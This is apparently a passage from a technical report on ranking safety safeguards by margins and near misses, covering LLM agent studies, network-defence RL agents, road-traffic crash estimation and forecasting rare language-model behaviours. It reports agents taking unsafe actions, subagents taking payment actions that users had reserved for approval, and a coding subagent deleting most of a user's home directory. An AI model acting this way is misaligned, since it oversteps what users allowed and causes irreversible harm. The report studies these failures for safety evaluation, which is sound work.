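Zhang and colleagues also tested an audit tool as a safeguard. It returns all the hidden facts when the agent asks. On matched tests, the tool reduced the share of tasks with an unsafe action for all ten models, by 0.7 to 45.3 percentage points. GLM-4.7-Flash, which benefited least, used the tool in only 1.7% of tests in the unsafe world. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which benefited most, acted unsafely with the tool but not without it on 2% of tasks.

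The agents' margins without the tool did not reliably predict how they ranked with it. Claude-Haiku-5.5 had a larger margin than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but with the tool available it acted unsafely on 15.3% of tasks, compared with 9.3% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek asked for the missing facts in 92% of tests in the unsafe world, compared with 48% for Claude. Evaluators should therefore remeasure the margin after adding a safeguard that changes what the agent can find out.

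### Money left and steps left

Other margins do not require hidden facts. A useful margin must get smaller as the agent gets closer to harm, reach zero exactly when harm occurs, and shrink early enough to produce near misses. These conditions come from this report's analysis of what ranking by margins requires, and the studies of language agents discussed in this section do not test them.

The number of missing facts only partly meets the first condition, because an agent is sometimes more careful with less evidence. Zhang and colleagues' counts imply 1,023 cases across the ten models in which a model failed a task with full evidence. In 27 of these cases, the same model acted safely in every test of that task with a critical fact missing, either by chance or because it noticed that the fact was missing.

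Money left before a limit is easy to use as a safety margin because amounts can be ranked and zero marks the limit. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines the margin for a shopping agent as its budget minus the total in its cart. The agent has a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. The paper's trained safeguard and GPT-4o each succeeded on seven of only eight starting carts. The dollar margins at checkout could have helped to distinguish them, but the comparison reports only success rates.

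The evaluator has to decide when to measure the money left. An over-budget cart does no harm until checkout, so the margin can be negative while the agent can still fix it. Pandya and colleagues' theory therefore uses the best margin the agent can still achieve. Suppose the budget is $50, the cart holds $90 of goods, the two most expensive items cost $25 and $20, and the agent can remove only two items. The lowest total it can reach is $45, so its best achievable margin is $5. If it removes a $5 item first, the lowest reachable total becomes $60 and the best margin falls to −$10, which shows before the purchase that overspending is unavoidable.

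The margin must also account for the running total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the whole run breaks a cumulative limit. Five payments of $3,000 are each $2,000 below a $5,000 per-payment limit, but together they exceed a $10,000 total cap by $5,000.

The figures used to calculate a safety margin must come from the real accounts, not from the agent. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a checking program accepted an agent's claim that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. That claim implied a margin of $8, but the booking system rejected the payment because the balance was too low.

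The number of steps left before an irreversible action, like the time-left margin for robots, may give little warning, because one command can take an agent from routine work to serious harm. A payment that needs a draft, an approval and a final confirmation has several steps to count. But *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a coding agent was asked to clean up one project directory, and its subagent issued a delete command that destroyed most of the user's home directory.

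Evidence on task failure also suggests that the warning time varies widely. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the step at which the agent lost the task in each of 60 coding runs. That step was among the first five in nine runs and was the last step in nine others.

### Skipped checks and lost instructions

Evaluators can also count near misses, which are runs in which an agent skipped a safety check but did no harm. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studied airline agents that should, for example, look up when a customer booked before cancelling a reservation. An agent that takes the customer's word for it still gets the right result if the customer is honest. Such near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of runs in which the agent changed a record.

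Each check is either done or skipped, so this measure cannot show degrees of closeness to harm, but skipped checks may be common enough to count even when harmful events are too rare. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applies a similar measure to changes made in successful runs. It warns that zeros on its telecom tasks do not show that the methods are equally careful, because its test for skipped checks cannot distinguish between the methods on those tasks.

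Ranking whole systems by their near misses can also give the wrong order. Xu and colleagues gave teams of agents office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions, such as issuing a payment, for later approval. A lead agent divided the work and passed instructions down to the agents that used the tools. A run counted as a near miss if the user's restriction got lost or weakened along the way but no agent took a reserved action. The table shows averages over four team structures, calculated from the paper's figures.

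| Lead model | Acting model | Restriction lost | Reserved action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

The all-Nano team took reserved actions about nine times as often as the all-Sol team, even though it lost the restriction far less often than any other team. At least four-fifths of its violations happened on tasks where the restriction had not been lost, so counting lost restrictions would have missed them. The all-Sol team lost the restriction in nearly half its runs, but the agents that used the tools usually refrained from reserved actions anyway. When Nano replaced those agents, the violation rate rose to 24.9%. Counting lost restrictions was therefore a poor way to rank the teams, but it did reveal how much the all-Sol team's safety depended on which model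 used the tools.

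## Network-defence agents: when the tail average and the incident rate disagree

A tail average can rank safeguards wrongly if it measures something other than closeness to harm. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained teams of software agents to defend a simulated company network. One method had the best tail average (the average score over its worst runs) but more catastrophic runs than similar methods. Another had a far worse tail average but no catastrophic runs.

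### The network and its score

The agents were tested on CAGE Challenge 4, a public benchmark for automated network defence. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network, where the attacker starts. Simulated users work on the machines and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. Five agents defend the network for 500 steps. They can inspect a machine, remove a malicious process, set up a decoy or block traffic between zones. They can also restore a machine from a clean copy, which takes it offline temporarily.

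A run's score, called its return, is a sum of penalties, so a return closer to zero is better. The defenders lose points when a user's task fails, a user cannot reach a service, or the attacker disrupts a machine. *HiComm* (2026) lists the penalties by zone and mission phase. In the zone with the heaviest penalties during a mission, the penalty for a failed task is 10 points, the same as for a disruption by the attacker, even if the task failed only because a defender was restoring the machine.

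Silva's tail statistic is the 10% CVaR of the return, which is the average return over the worst tenth of runs. The harmful event is a catastrophic run, which Silva defines separately as one with a mean alert level above 8. Silva treats such a level as a sign that the attacker has compromised many machines at once. The paper gives no formula for the alert level.

### Training with and without limits

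Most of the methods are versions of MAPPO, in which the agents learn by trial and error to increase their return. During training, a shared model uses all five agents' observations to estimate how well the team is doing. MAPPO-MLP represents those observations as a list of numbers. MAPPO-GNN and MAPPO-GAT represent them as a graph of connected machines, and MAPPO-GAT also learns how much weight to give each connection. In a simpler method, IPPO, each agent learns separately.

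C-MAPPO-GAT adds three limits per run: 50 Restore actions, 20 changes to traffic rules and 10 Restores without a visible alert. Each limit has a penalty weight λ, which the program updates after every batch of runs:

new λ = max(0, λ + 0.01 × (average count − limit))

If the agents average 355 Restores against a limit of 50, the weight rises by 3.05 and the next round of training discourages Restores more strongly. Once the agents reach a limit, a hard rule also blocks further actions of that kind.

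### The ranking reversal

The table gives the results for five methods. The counts are calculated from the published rates, and the intervals treat runs as independent. For C-MAPPO-GAT, the last column gives the zero-count bound.

| Method | Runs (training seeds) | Average return | Average of worst 10% | Catastrophic runs | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-GAT | 600 (3) | −3,979 | −5,864 | 21 (3.5%) | 2.2% to 5.3% |
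| MAPPO-GNN | 100 (1) | −4,387 | −6,108 | 1 (1.0%) | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| MAPPO-MLP | 200 (1) | −3,937 | −6,226 | 3 (1.5%) | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| IPPO | 600 (3) | −4,254 | −6,299 | 7 (1.2%) | 0.5% to 2.4% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 600 (3) | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0 | up to 0.5% |

MAPPO-GAT has the best tail average of the five but also the highest catastrophic rate, while C-MAPPO-GAT has the worst tail average but the lowest catastrophic rate. Silva notes both results and concludes that reading the network as a graph improves the worst returns but does not by itself remove catastrophic runs.

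### Which differences could be chance?

The three MAPPO versions without limits are too close to rank by catastrophic rate. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.23 for MAPPO-GAT against MAPPO-MLP and about 0.35 for MAPPO-GAT against MAPPO-GNN. Their order by tail average is uncertain too. If returns are roughly normal, sampling error alone could produce gaps as large as those between MAPPO-GAT and the other two.

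Among the methods without limits, IPPO provides better evidence of a reversal because it had as many runs and seeds as MAPPO-GAT. Its tail average is 435 points worse than MAPPO-GAT's, more than sampling error would normally produce, but it had a third as many catastrophic runs (p about 0.01).

C-MAPPO-GAT had no catastrophic runs and MAPPO-GAT had 21, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). The p-value is about 0.015 when C-MAPPO-GAT is compared with either IPPO or MAPPO-MLP. It is 0.14 for the comparison with MAPPO-GNN, so chance could explain that difference.

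All these tests overstate the evidence because they treat runs as independent, when runs from the same trained team share the effects of its training. Silva trained two more MAPPO-GAT teams and tested each in 300 runs. Of those 600 runs, 38 were catastrophic, compared with 21 of the first 600. If all the runs were independent and had the same catastrophe rate, a difference at least this large would occur only about 3% of the time. If differences between training seeds doubled the variance, the difference between MAPPO-GAT and IPPO would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

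In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found a similar problem with returns on the same benchmark. They retrained KEEP, one of the benchmark's two reference defenders, from three seeds. The average returns ranged from −317 to −190, a much wider spread than they got from repeatedly testing the released version.

After the longer training, C-MAPPO-GAT again had a much worse tail average than MAPPO-GAT (−9,594 compared with −5,848) but no catastrophic runs in 600. Over both sets, with five seeds per method, C-MAPPO-GAT had no catastrophic runs in 1,200, while MAPPO-GAT had 59 in 1,200.

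Silva's runs also seem to be the training runs themselves, since the paper gives the same numbers of episodes as training lengths. If so, the rates include early runs in which the agents had learned little, which puts methods with only 100 runs at a disadvantage. CVaR-MAPPO, which learns only from the worst tenth of each batch by return, had 9 catastrophic runs in 100. It had probably learned almost nothing yet, since its average return (−5,131) and its Restores per run (430) were almost the same as those of a policy that chose actions at random (−5,149 and 426). Silva also attributes CVaR-MAPPO's poor result to the short training.

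### Thirty runs of two add-ons

Silva also tested ACD³-GAT, which combines the limits with several other components, including extra weight on the worst returns. It had 2 catastrophic runs in 600 and exceeded the Restore limit in 13.8% of runs. Two add-ons, a gate for referring decisions to a person and a screen that predicts how a compromise would spread, were each tested in 30 runs from one seed. Both had no catastrophic runs and exceeded the limit in 10% of runs.

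The paper warns that 30 runs are too few to identify a stable effect of either add-on. At ACD³-GAT's observed incident rate, a set of 30 runs would have no incidents about 90% of the time. The observed 10% incident rate comes from three of 30 runs, with an interval from 2% to 27%.

The results for the two add-ons are identical. The gate was supposed to act when the agent's confidence fell below a threshold, but the threshold was zero, so low confidence could never trigger it.

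### Why return gives a different order

A run can have a very low return without a catastrophe. C-MAPPO-GAT lost about 19 points per step in its worst tenth of runs, and many small losses across the network can add up to that. The limits allow few Restores, so the attacker can stay on machines longer while users keep losing work. MAPPO-GAT restores machines 355 times per run, which raises its return but exceeds the limit of 50 in every run.

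The return also includes penalties unrelated to the attacker. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point for every Restore command, although the benchmark's published reward tables do not list this penalty. It made up 41% of KEEP's total loss and accounted for 40 points of the 51-point gap between KEEP and the other reference defender, H-MARL Expert.

In another of their tests, two versions of a simple restoring rule carried out the same actions in all 100 runs, yet one scored 327 points lower on average because it also sent Restore commands to agents that were still busy. The simulator discards such commands but still deducts points for them. Ranking by return can therefore place one defender above another even when events on the network were identical.

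*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) points out that the return also includes penalties from the contractor's network, which the agents cannot defend. These penalties can push a run into the worst tenth even when the agents have not failed.

### The margin for the stated harm

For Silva's definition of a catastrophic run, the margin is

margin = 8 − mean alert level

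This margin reaches zero where the catastrophe begins, except that a run at exactly 8 does not count as catastrophic.

The paper reports only how many runs went above 8, which is not enough to rank the methods by this margin. MAPPO-GAT's minimum margin must be negative, and C-MAPPO-GAT's must be zero or more. The recorded runs are available from Silva on request, and their alerts should be enough to calculate the margins.

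### Does a high alert level mean danger?

The policies that do not learn raise doubts about the alert level itself.

| Policy | Restores per run | Average of worst 10% | Catastrophic runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 426 | −6,737 | 15 of 140 |
| Restore on every malicious-process alert | 116 | −10,456 | 0 of 140 |
| Never act | 0 | −8,984 | 0 of 140 |

A defender that never acts leaves the attacker free to spread, yet none of its 140 runs was catastrophic. If its true rate of catastrophic runs were 3.5%, the same as MAPPO-GAT's, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%.

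The pattern holds across all 13 methods in Silva's main comparison, leaving out the two add-ons. The nine methods that used more than 300 Restores per run had 75 catastrophic runs in 2,040. The other four, including C-MAPPO-GAT and ACD³-GAT, used fewer than 120 Restores per run and had 2 catastrophic runs in 1,480, but they also had the worst tail averages.

One possible explanation is that active defenders cause or discover more alerts. Rice and colleagues saw extra alerts with a defender that set up decoys, and *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* explains that agents have to monitor and analyse machines to find compromised ones. A passive defender might therefore see few alerts while the attacker does more damage. Silva does not test this explanation.

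Alerts are also a weak sign of compromise. Rice and colleagues found that the benchmark's standard attacker was present 28.5% of the time on machines that had raised an alert since they were last cleaned, compared with about 21% for all defended machines. Nearly half of the attacker's presence was on machines without such an alert. Silva's alert level may be calculated differently, but it uses the same kind of alerts.

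C-MAPPO-GAT's zero is therefore good evidence that it avoids high alert levels, but not that it keeps attackers out. Its average return (−6,992) was slightly worse than that of the policy that never acted (−6,792), so it may have prevented little damage. A margin based on alerts would have the same weakness. For a network compromise, the evaluator should instead use the simulator's record of which machines the attacker controls. For example, if the harm is losing more than ten critical machines at once, the margin is ten minus the largest number lost at any one time.

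### Checking the zero point

Before using a tail statistic, an evaluator should check that zero on its scale is the point where the harm begins. A return of zero means that the defenders received no penalties, and no return value separates catastrophic runs from the rest. Subtracting a constant would not fix this, because a catastrophic run can have a higher return than a run without a catastrophe.

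An evaluator can use the recorded runs to check whether low returns identify the catastrophic runs. MAPPO-GAT had 21 catastrophic runs, and its tail average comes from the 60 runs with the worst returns. If return were unrelated to the alert level, about two of the 21 would be among those 60. If nearly all of them were, return would at least be a useful warning for that method. The evaluator should repeat the check across methods, since C-MAPPO-GAT had low returns without high alert levels.

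The correct margin for the limit on Restores is 50 minus the number used. ACD³-GAT used 48.2 on average, leaving an average margin of 1.8, but exceeded the limit in 83 of 600 runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes the same problem in other simulated tasks, where a policy can keep its average cost within a budget while a small share of runs go far over it. Its tail statistic compares the cost of the worst tenth of runs with the budget, so its zero point is correct.

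When violations are rare, estimates based on violation counts or CVaR become unstable. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead uses the mean and variance of the cost to calculate an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the budget. This bound is more stable and does not assume a normal distribution, but it is deliberately cautious, so it could misrank safeguards, as Baheri and Wei's certified bounds did.

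## Road traffic: from near misses to crash estimates

Road-safety researchers have long had to judge whether a new junction layout or signal timing is safer when a single site has too few crashes to tell. Unlike the returns in the network-defence study, their usual margin reaches zero exactly when the harmful event happens, in this case when two vehicles touch. They also have a method for estimating the probability of a crash from this margin.

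### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. For a car following another in the same lane, TTC is the gap divided by the difference in speed. If the gap is 15 metres and the follower is 5 metres per second faster, TTC is 3 seconds. TTC changes during an encounter between two vehicles, so researchers take its smallest value as the margin of the encounter, just as the closest point is the margin of a run.

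Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, sort encounters into ordinary interactions, conflicts that approach a collision, and near misses (conflicts severe enough to deserve review). A common cut-off for time to collision (TTC) is 1.5 seconds. Dividing gap by speed gives TTC only for vehicles moving in line. For turning and crossing traffic, researchers predict the future outlines of both vehicles and find when the outlines first overlap.

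Risky patterns at a junction can persist for years before they cause enough crashes to show up in the records, as Salah and colleagues point out. Suppose one junction has three crashes a year and a redesigned one has two. The variance of a yearly crash count is roughly equal to its mean, so a sample-size calculation like the one for comparing two incident rates gives

7.849 × (3 + 2) / (3 − 2)² ≈ 39 years

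of records from each junction. The traffic would have changed many times over by then.

An older technique estimates crashes by multiplying the number of conflicts by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains the advantage of the newer approach, which estimates crash risk from how much the closeness of encounters varies and needs neither a fixed ratio nor crash records.

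### From the closest encounters to a crash probability

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. A researcher divides the data into blocks and keeps only the largest value from each. If the blocks are long and the values are independent, then for most common distributions these maxima approximately follow the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, a single family of curves, much as averages approximately follow the bell curve.

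Small TTCs are the dangerous ones, so researchers put a minus sign in front. A TTC of 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5, the largest value in a block is the closest call, and a crash is at zero. The probability that a block's extreme is at most x is

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ sets where the extremes cluster, and the scale σ sets how widely they spread. The shape parameter ξ determines how the curve continues beyond the data. If ξ is negative, the distribution has no values above μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)) and the tail falls off exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail falls off more slowly.

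The crash risk per block is the fitted probability that negated TTC reaches zero:

1 − G(0) = 1 − exp(−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ))

A related method fits a curve to every value beyond a threshold instead of to one value per block. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses this method on simulated traffic.

### How the shape changes the answer

For example, at a site with a location of −1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3 seconds, where each encounter is one block, the ratio −μ/σ is 5, so the bracket in the formula is 1 + 5ξ. With a shape ξ of −0.1, the bracket is 0.5 and the exponent is 10. Since 0.5^10 is 0.00098, the crash risk is about 0.001 per encounter.

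| Shape ξ | Half of encounters have a TTC below | One in ten has a TTC below | Crash risk per encounter | Crashes in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.39 s | 0.96 s | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1.39 s | 0.90 s | 0.001 | 10 |
| 0 | 1.39 s | 0.82 s | 0.007 | 67 |
| +0.1 | 1.39 s | 0.74 s | 0.017 | 172 |

Typical encounters look the same in all four rows, and even the closest tenth differ by only about 0.2 seconds. Yet the estimated risk ranges from zero to 172 crashes in 10,000 encounters. It is exactly zero for the curve with a shape of −0.2 because that curve ends at the crash point.

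A few dozen encounters are too few to estimate the shape this precisely. When the true shape is near zero, the standard large-sample formula for a GEV fit to n encounters gives a standard error of about 0.69/√n. With 50 encounters that is 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.19. Even if the location and scale were known exactly, the crash risk could then range from practically zero to 3%. The zero-count bound for 50 encounters without a crash is 5.8%, so the fit would improve on simple counting by only a factor of two. Narrowing the interval for the shape to ±0.05 would take about 730 encounters, and the risk would still range from 0.3% to 1.1%.

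Ranking two designs can be easier than estimating either one's risk. Suppose a second design has the same scale but a location of −1.2 seconds, so its encounters are typically 0.3 seconds closer. If both designs have the same shape, the second has the higher crash risk at every shape in the table, by a factor of two at a shape of +0.1 and six at −0.1. An evaluator who knows that the designs share a shape can therefore rank them without knowing its value.

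If the two designs don't have the same shape, the order can reverse. With a shape of 0 for the first design and −0.2 for the second, the first is about 21 times as dangerous even though its typical encounters are less close. When each shape is estimated from 50 encounters, the standard error of the difference is 0.14, so an evaluator would usually miss a difference of 0.2.

Analysts can easily assume a shared shape without noticing. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) assesses a signal change that gives pedestrians a head start over turning cars, and allows the change to affect only one parameter of the fitted tail. This is a sensible simplification when data are limited, but it means the analysis cannot detect a change in any of the other parameters.

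A proportional error in measuring TTC, such as measuring every value 20% too long, would not change the estimate, because the formula uses only the shape and the ratio of location to scale. But if every true TTC were shorter than measured by a constant 0.1 seconds, the risk at a shape of zero would be 0.009 instead of 0.007.

### Six sites recorded by Waymo cars

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to sensor recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars at two sites each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Each recording lasts 20 seconds and gives the position and speed of each vehicle ten times a second. The researchers treated each vehicle as a circle, assumed that it would keep its current steering and acceleration, and calculated when two circles would touch.

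Each pair of vehicles in conflict formed one block, represented by its smallest TTC. This gave 45 to 108 blocks per site. Studies based on long video recordings often use blocks of several minutes that contain many separate encounters. A block here contains at most 200 readings of the same two vehicles, taken a tenth of a second apart and strongly dependent on each other, so there is less theoretical reason to expect the minima to follow a GEV curve.

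To make up for the small samples, Anis and colleagues fitted the two sites in each city together using a hierarchical Bayesian model. This model gives each site its own parameters but assumes that they come from a common distribution, which pulls the estimates for a site with little data towards those for the others. They also added covariates, which are measured properties of an encounter that can shift the location or scale parameter. Of those they tried, they kept the speeds and accelerations of the two vehicles.

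The table compares the fit they preferred with their simplest fit, which has one set of parameters per city and no covariates. The crash risks come from putting the simplest fit's published averages into the formula above.

| City | Encounters | Shape in simplest fit | Shapes at the two sites in preferred fit | Crash risk per encounter in simplest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 153 | 0.30 | 0.56 and 0.22 | 3.4% |
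| Phoenix | 106 | −0.55 | 0.04 and 0.03 | 0.05% |
| Los Angeles | 163 | 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.06 | 7.9% |

A risk of 7.9% would mean about 13 crashes among the 163 encounters in Los Angeles, which is not credible for ordinary city traffic. The simplest fit still matches the average TTC there, so an evaluator who checked only typical encounters would miss the error.

The Phoenix estimate is sensitive to small changes in the shape parameter. The fitted curve ends 0.02 seconds beyond the crash point. If the shape were −0.56 instead of −0.55, the curve would end before the crash point and the estimated crash risk would be exactly zero. The 95% interval for the shape runs from −0.68 to −0.42. At the upper end, with the other two parameters held at their estimates, the crash risk is 3.5%.

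Adding covariates moved the Phoenix shape from strongly negative to almost zero. A software setting may have ruled out negative shapes, although the paper describes a prior that allows them. At one site the interval runs from 0.0006 to 0.101 and the standard deviation equals the mean, as happens when an estimate can't go below zero and is close to that limit. The Los Angeles shapes have the same pattern. The change could also mean that speed and acceleration explain most of the variation, but the intervals suggest that the limit is the reason.

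A shape parameter held at zero or above would overstate the most extreme events, and the fitted model does overstate them. Anis and colleagues held back part of the data and compared the number of near misses the preferred model predicted with the number observed. The table shows the totals across the six sites.

| Encounters with a TTC below | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 83.3 | 76 |
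| 0.7 s | 49.0 | 38 |
| 0.5 s | 22.4 | 15 |
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 2 |

The model overestimates the number of near misses by 10% at 0.9 seconds and by about 50% at 0.5 seconds. Some observed counts of severe near misses fall outside the model's 95% intervals, which Anis and colleagues attribute to the small samples. A crash estimate extends the same curve further, to a TTC of zero.

The model ranked the sites better than it predicted their counts. At 0.9 seconds, the six sites ranked in the same order by expected and observed counts, apart from a tie. Part of this agreement is automatic, because sites with more encounters have more near misses. At 0.5 seconds, the site with the second-highest expected count had one observed near miss, tied for the fewest.

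### A corridor in Miami

In the follow-up, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) used more sites and a more realistic geometry. They divided a stretch of Biscayne Boulevard into 10 intersections and 18 one-way road segments, and used 11-second recordings from Argoverse-2, another collection from self-driving cars. They modelled vehicles as rectangles and also measured the time until a vehicle would hit a kerb or median. They again treated each encounter as one block. Their hierarchical model shared information among the 28 locations and let some effects, such as that of closing speed, vary between them.

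The shape estimates here were clearly negative, but their values depended on the model. For vehicle encounters at intersections, the estimate was −0.31 when the effects were the same at every location and −0.68 (95% interval −1.31 to −0.31) when the effects could vary by location. If the covariates are centred on their averages, as the size of the coefficients suggests, the curve for an average encounter ends at a TTC of about 1.1 seconds. The model would then give an average encounter no chance of a crash, and all the predicted risk would come from encounters with unusual speeds or distances.

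Anis and colleagues tested the model on the 30% of encounters they had held back. The AUC (the measure used for the robot programs) for telling severe near misses from milder ones was 0.89 for vehicles on road segments and 0.82 for vehicles at intersections. For kerbs and medians it was 0.79 and 0.75.

These scores probably overstate how well the model predicts near misses, because it uses the distance and closing speed at the moment when TTC is smallest, and those two numbers largely determine TTC. A harder test would use only data from earlier in the encounter, or would predict near misses at a location whose data were not used to fit the model.

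The Miami model also had the earlier error: it predicted too many near misses at severe thresholds and too few at milder ones. Its crash risks don't describe average traffic, because Argoverse-2 was designed to over-represent unusual interactions. Anis and colleagues therefore present their estimates as a measure of relative risk, not as predictions of crash counts.

### Checks against crash records

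Neither study compared its estimates with real crashes. Waymo had removed locations and dates from its recordings, and the positions in the Miami crash records were too imprecise to match with particular encounters.

Earlier researchers compared estimated crashes with observed crashes, with mixed results. According to *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, Songchitruksa and Tarko, who introduced the approach in 2006, obtained promising estimates of total crashes over several years from video of traffic conflicts. Zheng and colleagues later compared estimated and observed lane-change crashes on freeways and found a relatively high error, although fitting all values beyond a threshold worked better than fitting only the most extreme value in each block.

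Some of that error is unavoidable. If a model correctly predicts an average of three crashes a year at a site, chance alone will make the yearly count vary between zero and six. A fair test therefore needs crash data from many sites or many years, and researchers turned to near misses because such data were scarce.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites evidence that extreme value methods predict crash frequency more accurately than regression models do. This supports using them instead of regression, but their estimates could still be far from the true crash rates. Ranking sites requires only that the estimates put them in the right order, which is simpler to test. Researchers could take pairs of sites with similar traffic and count how often the one with the higher estimated risk goes on to have more crashes.

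### Encounters that never become conflicts

Time to collision (TTC) is infinite when the following vehicle is no faster than the one ahead, however short the gap, because the gap is not closing. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) found that this was true of 51.2% of 745,540 moments of car-following on an expressway in Nanjing. An extreme value model fitted to the tail of the TTC data leaves all such moments out.

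Laughter proposes measuring how close the two cars would come if the leader braked now. The follower keeps its current acceleration during a reaction time and then brakes too. In the main setting, the reaction time is 1 second and both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 12 metres per second, 15 metres apart. If the leader braked, it would stop after 12 metres. A follower at constant speed would travel 12 metres while reacting and another 12 while braking, and would stop 3 metres behind the leader. If the follower were accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared, it would need 27.9 metres to stop and would hit the leader. TTC is infinite in both cases.

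With these settings, the imagined braking ended in a collision in 7.6% of the moments when TTC was infinite. The number depends heavily on the assumptions. Across 27 combinations of reaction time and braking strength, the share of moments that TTC classes as safe but that would end in a collision ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%.

Laughter had no crash records, so it checked the measure in a simulation. The collision rate rose from 22% to 60% as the follower's acceleration increased, with gaps of 12 to 20 metres and the same hard braking by the leader. The predicted and simulated smallest gaps had a rank correlation of 0.59. But the measure predicted contact in only 16.5% of cases, compared with 30.2% in the simulation, mainly because the simulated drivers braked more gently than the measure assumes. It was better at ranking situations by danger than at estimating how often they end in a crash.

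A first version of the simulation produced no collisions because the standard driver model keeps very large gaps. That zero came from the test environment, as it did with the test network that kept customers' routes apart. An evaluator who fitted a tail to data from those drivers would have estimated the risk for traffic more cautious than real traffic.

### Crashes that do not begin as near misses

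The main objection to this approach is that near misses and crashes may have different causes. A driver who cuts in closely may be watching the road and ready to brake, and so produces many small TTCs but few crashes. A driver who has fallen asleep may keep a normal distance until the car in front stops, and can then crash with no earlier near misses on record.

Researchers who use extreme value theory assume that crashes are extreme cases of ordinary driving. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes this assumption explicit and treats conflicts and collisions as extremes of everyday interactions at different levels of intensity. The assumption is reasonable for crashes that develop from misjudged gaps, where a slightly worse misjudgement turns a near miss into a collision, but much less convincing for crashes in which the driver is asleep and not judging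 gaps at all.

The Miami results show that different kinds of crash need separate models. At intersections, a higher closing speed strongly shifted the location parameter for encounters between vehicles but had no clear effect on the one for encounters with kerbs and medians. Anis and colleagues fitted the two kinds separately, which partly answers the objection, but this works only for causes that produce their own near misses.

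Pooling sites and adding covariates make the estimates less noisy but do not solve this problem, because the estimates still describe only recorded encounters. A sleeping driver, like the invoice agent's currency fault, will usually be missing from a small sample. In that case, a better model only describes alert drivers more precisely.

If sleeping drivers add the same risk under both designs, this omission makes the totals wrong but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can reverse when a design affects alert and sleeping drivers differently. For example, narrower lanes might lead alert drivers to slow down and leave longer gaps, which would improve every recorded margin, but would also give a sleeping driver less room to drift before hitting something.

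## Language models: forecasting the worst query from ten scores

Developers of language models face a problem like that of the road researchers. They test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may then send it billions, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing can still appear in use. OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how often its models will misbehave, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this works less well the rarer the behaviour is.

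In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics also used to estimate crashes from near misses.

### A score for each query

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The elicitation probability p is the chance that a query produces the unwanted output. A query with a p of 1% and one with a p of one in a million will both usually look safe if an evaluator tries each of them once, but the first is much closer to harm. The method converts p into a score:

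ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, 1% gives −1.5, 50% gives 0.37 and 99% gives 4.6. Any score converts to a p between 0 and 1, so a forecast made in scores never predicts a probability above 100%. A higher score means more danger, so the score works like a margin with the sign reversed. If the harm is a query that produces the unwanted output more than half the time, the margin is 0.37 − ψ.

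An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities for each next word can calculate the p of a particular sentence exactly, without generating any text. Otherwise the evaluator has to sample many answers to each query and count the unwanted ones. If p is 0.1%, a sample of 100 answers will contain no unwanted ones 90% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops a more precise way to estimate such small probabilities and suggests using its estimates as inputs to this forecast.

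For an agent, p is the share of runs of the same task that end in an incident. Estimating it from 100 runs on each of 1,000 tasks takes 100,000 runs, about ten times the 10,600 needed by counting incidents to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. The method is most useful when the evaluator can read p directly from the model, or when incidents are much rarer than these rates.

### Extending a line through ten points

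The evaluator sorts the m test queries by score and keeps the ten highest. About i/m of all queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest, and this share is the survival probability S. The evaluator then fits a straight line to the ten points by least squares:

log S = aψ + b

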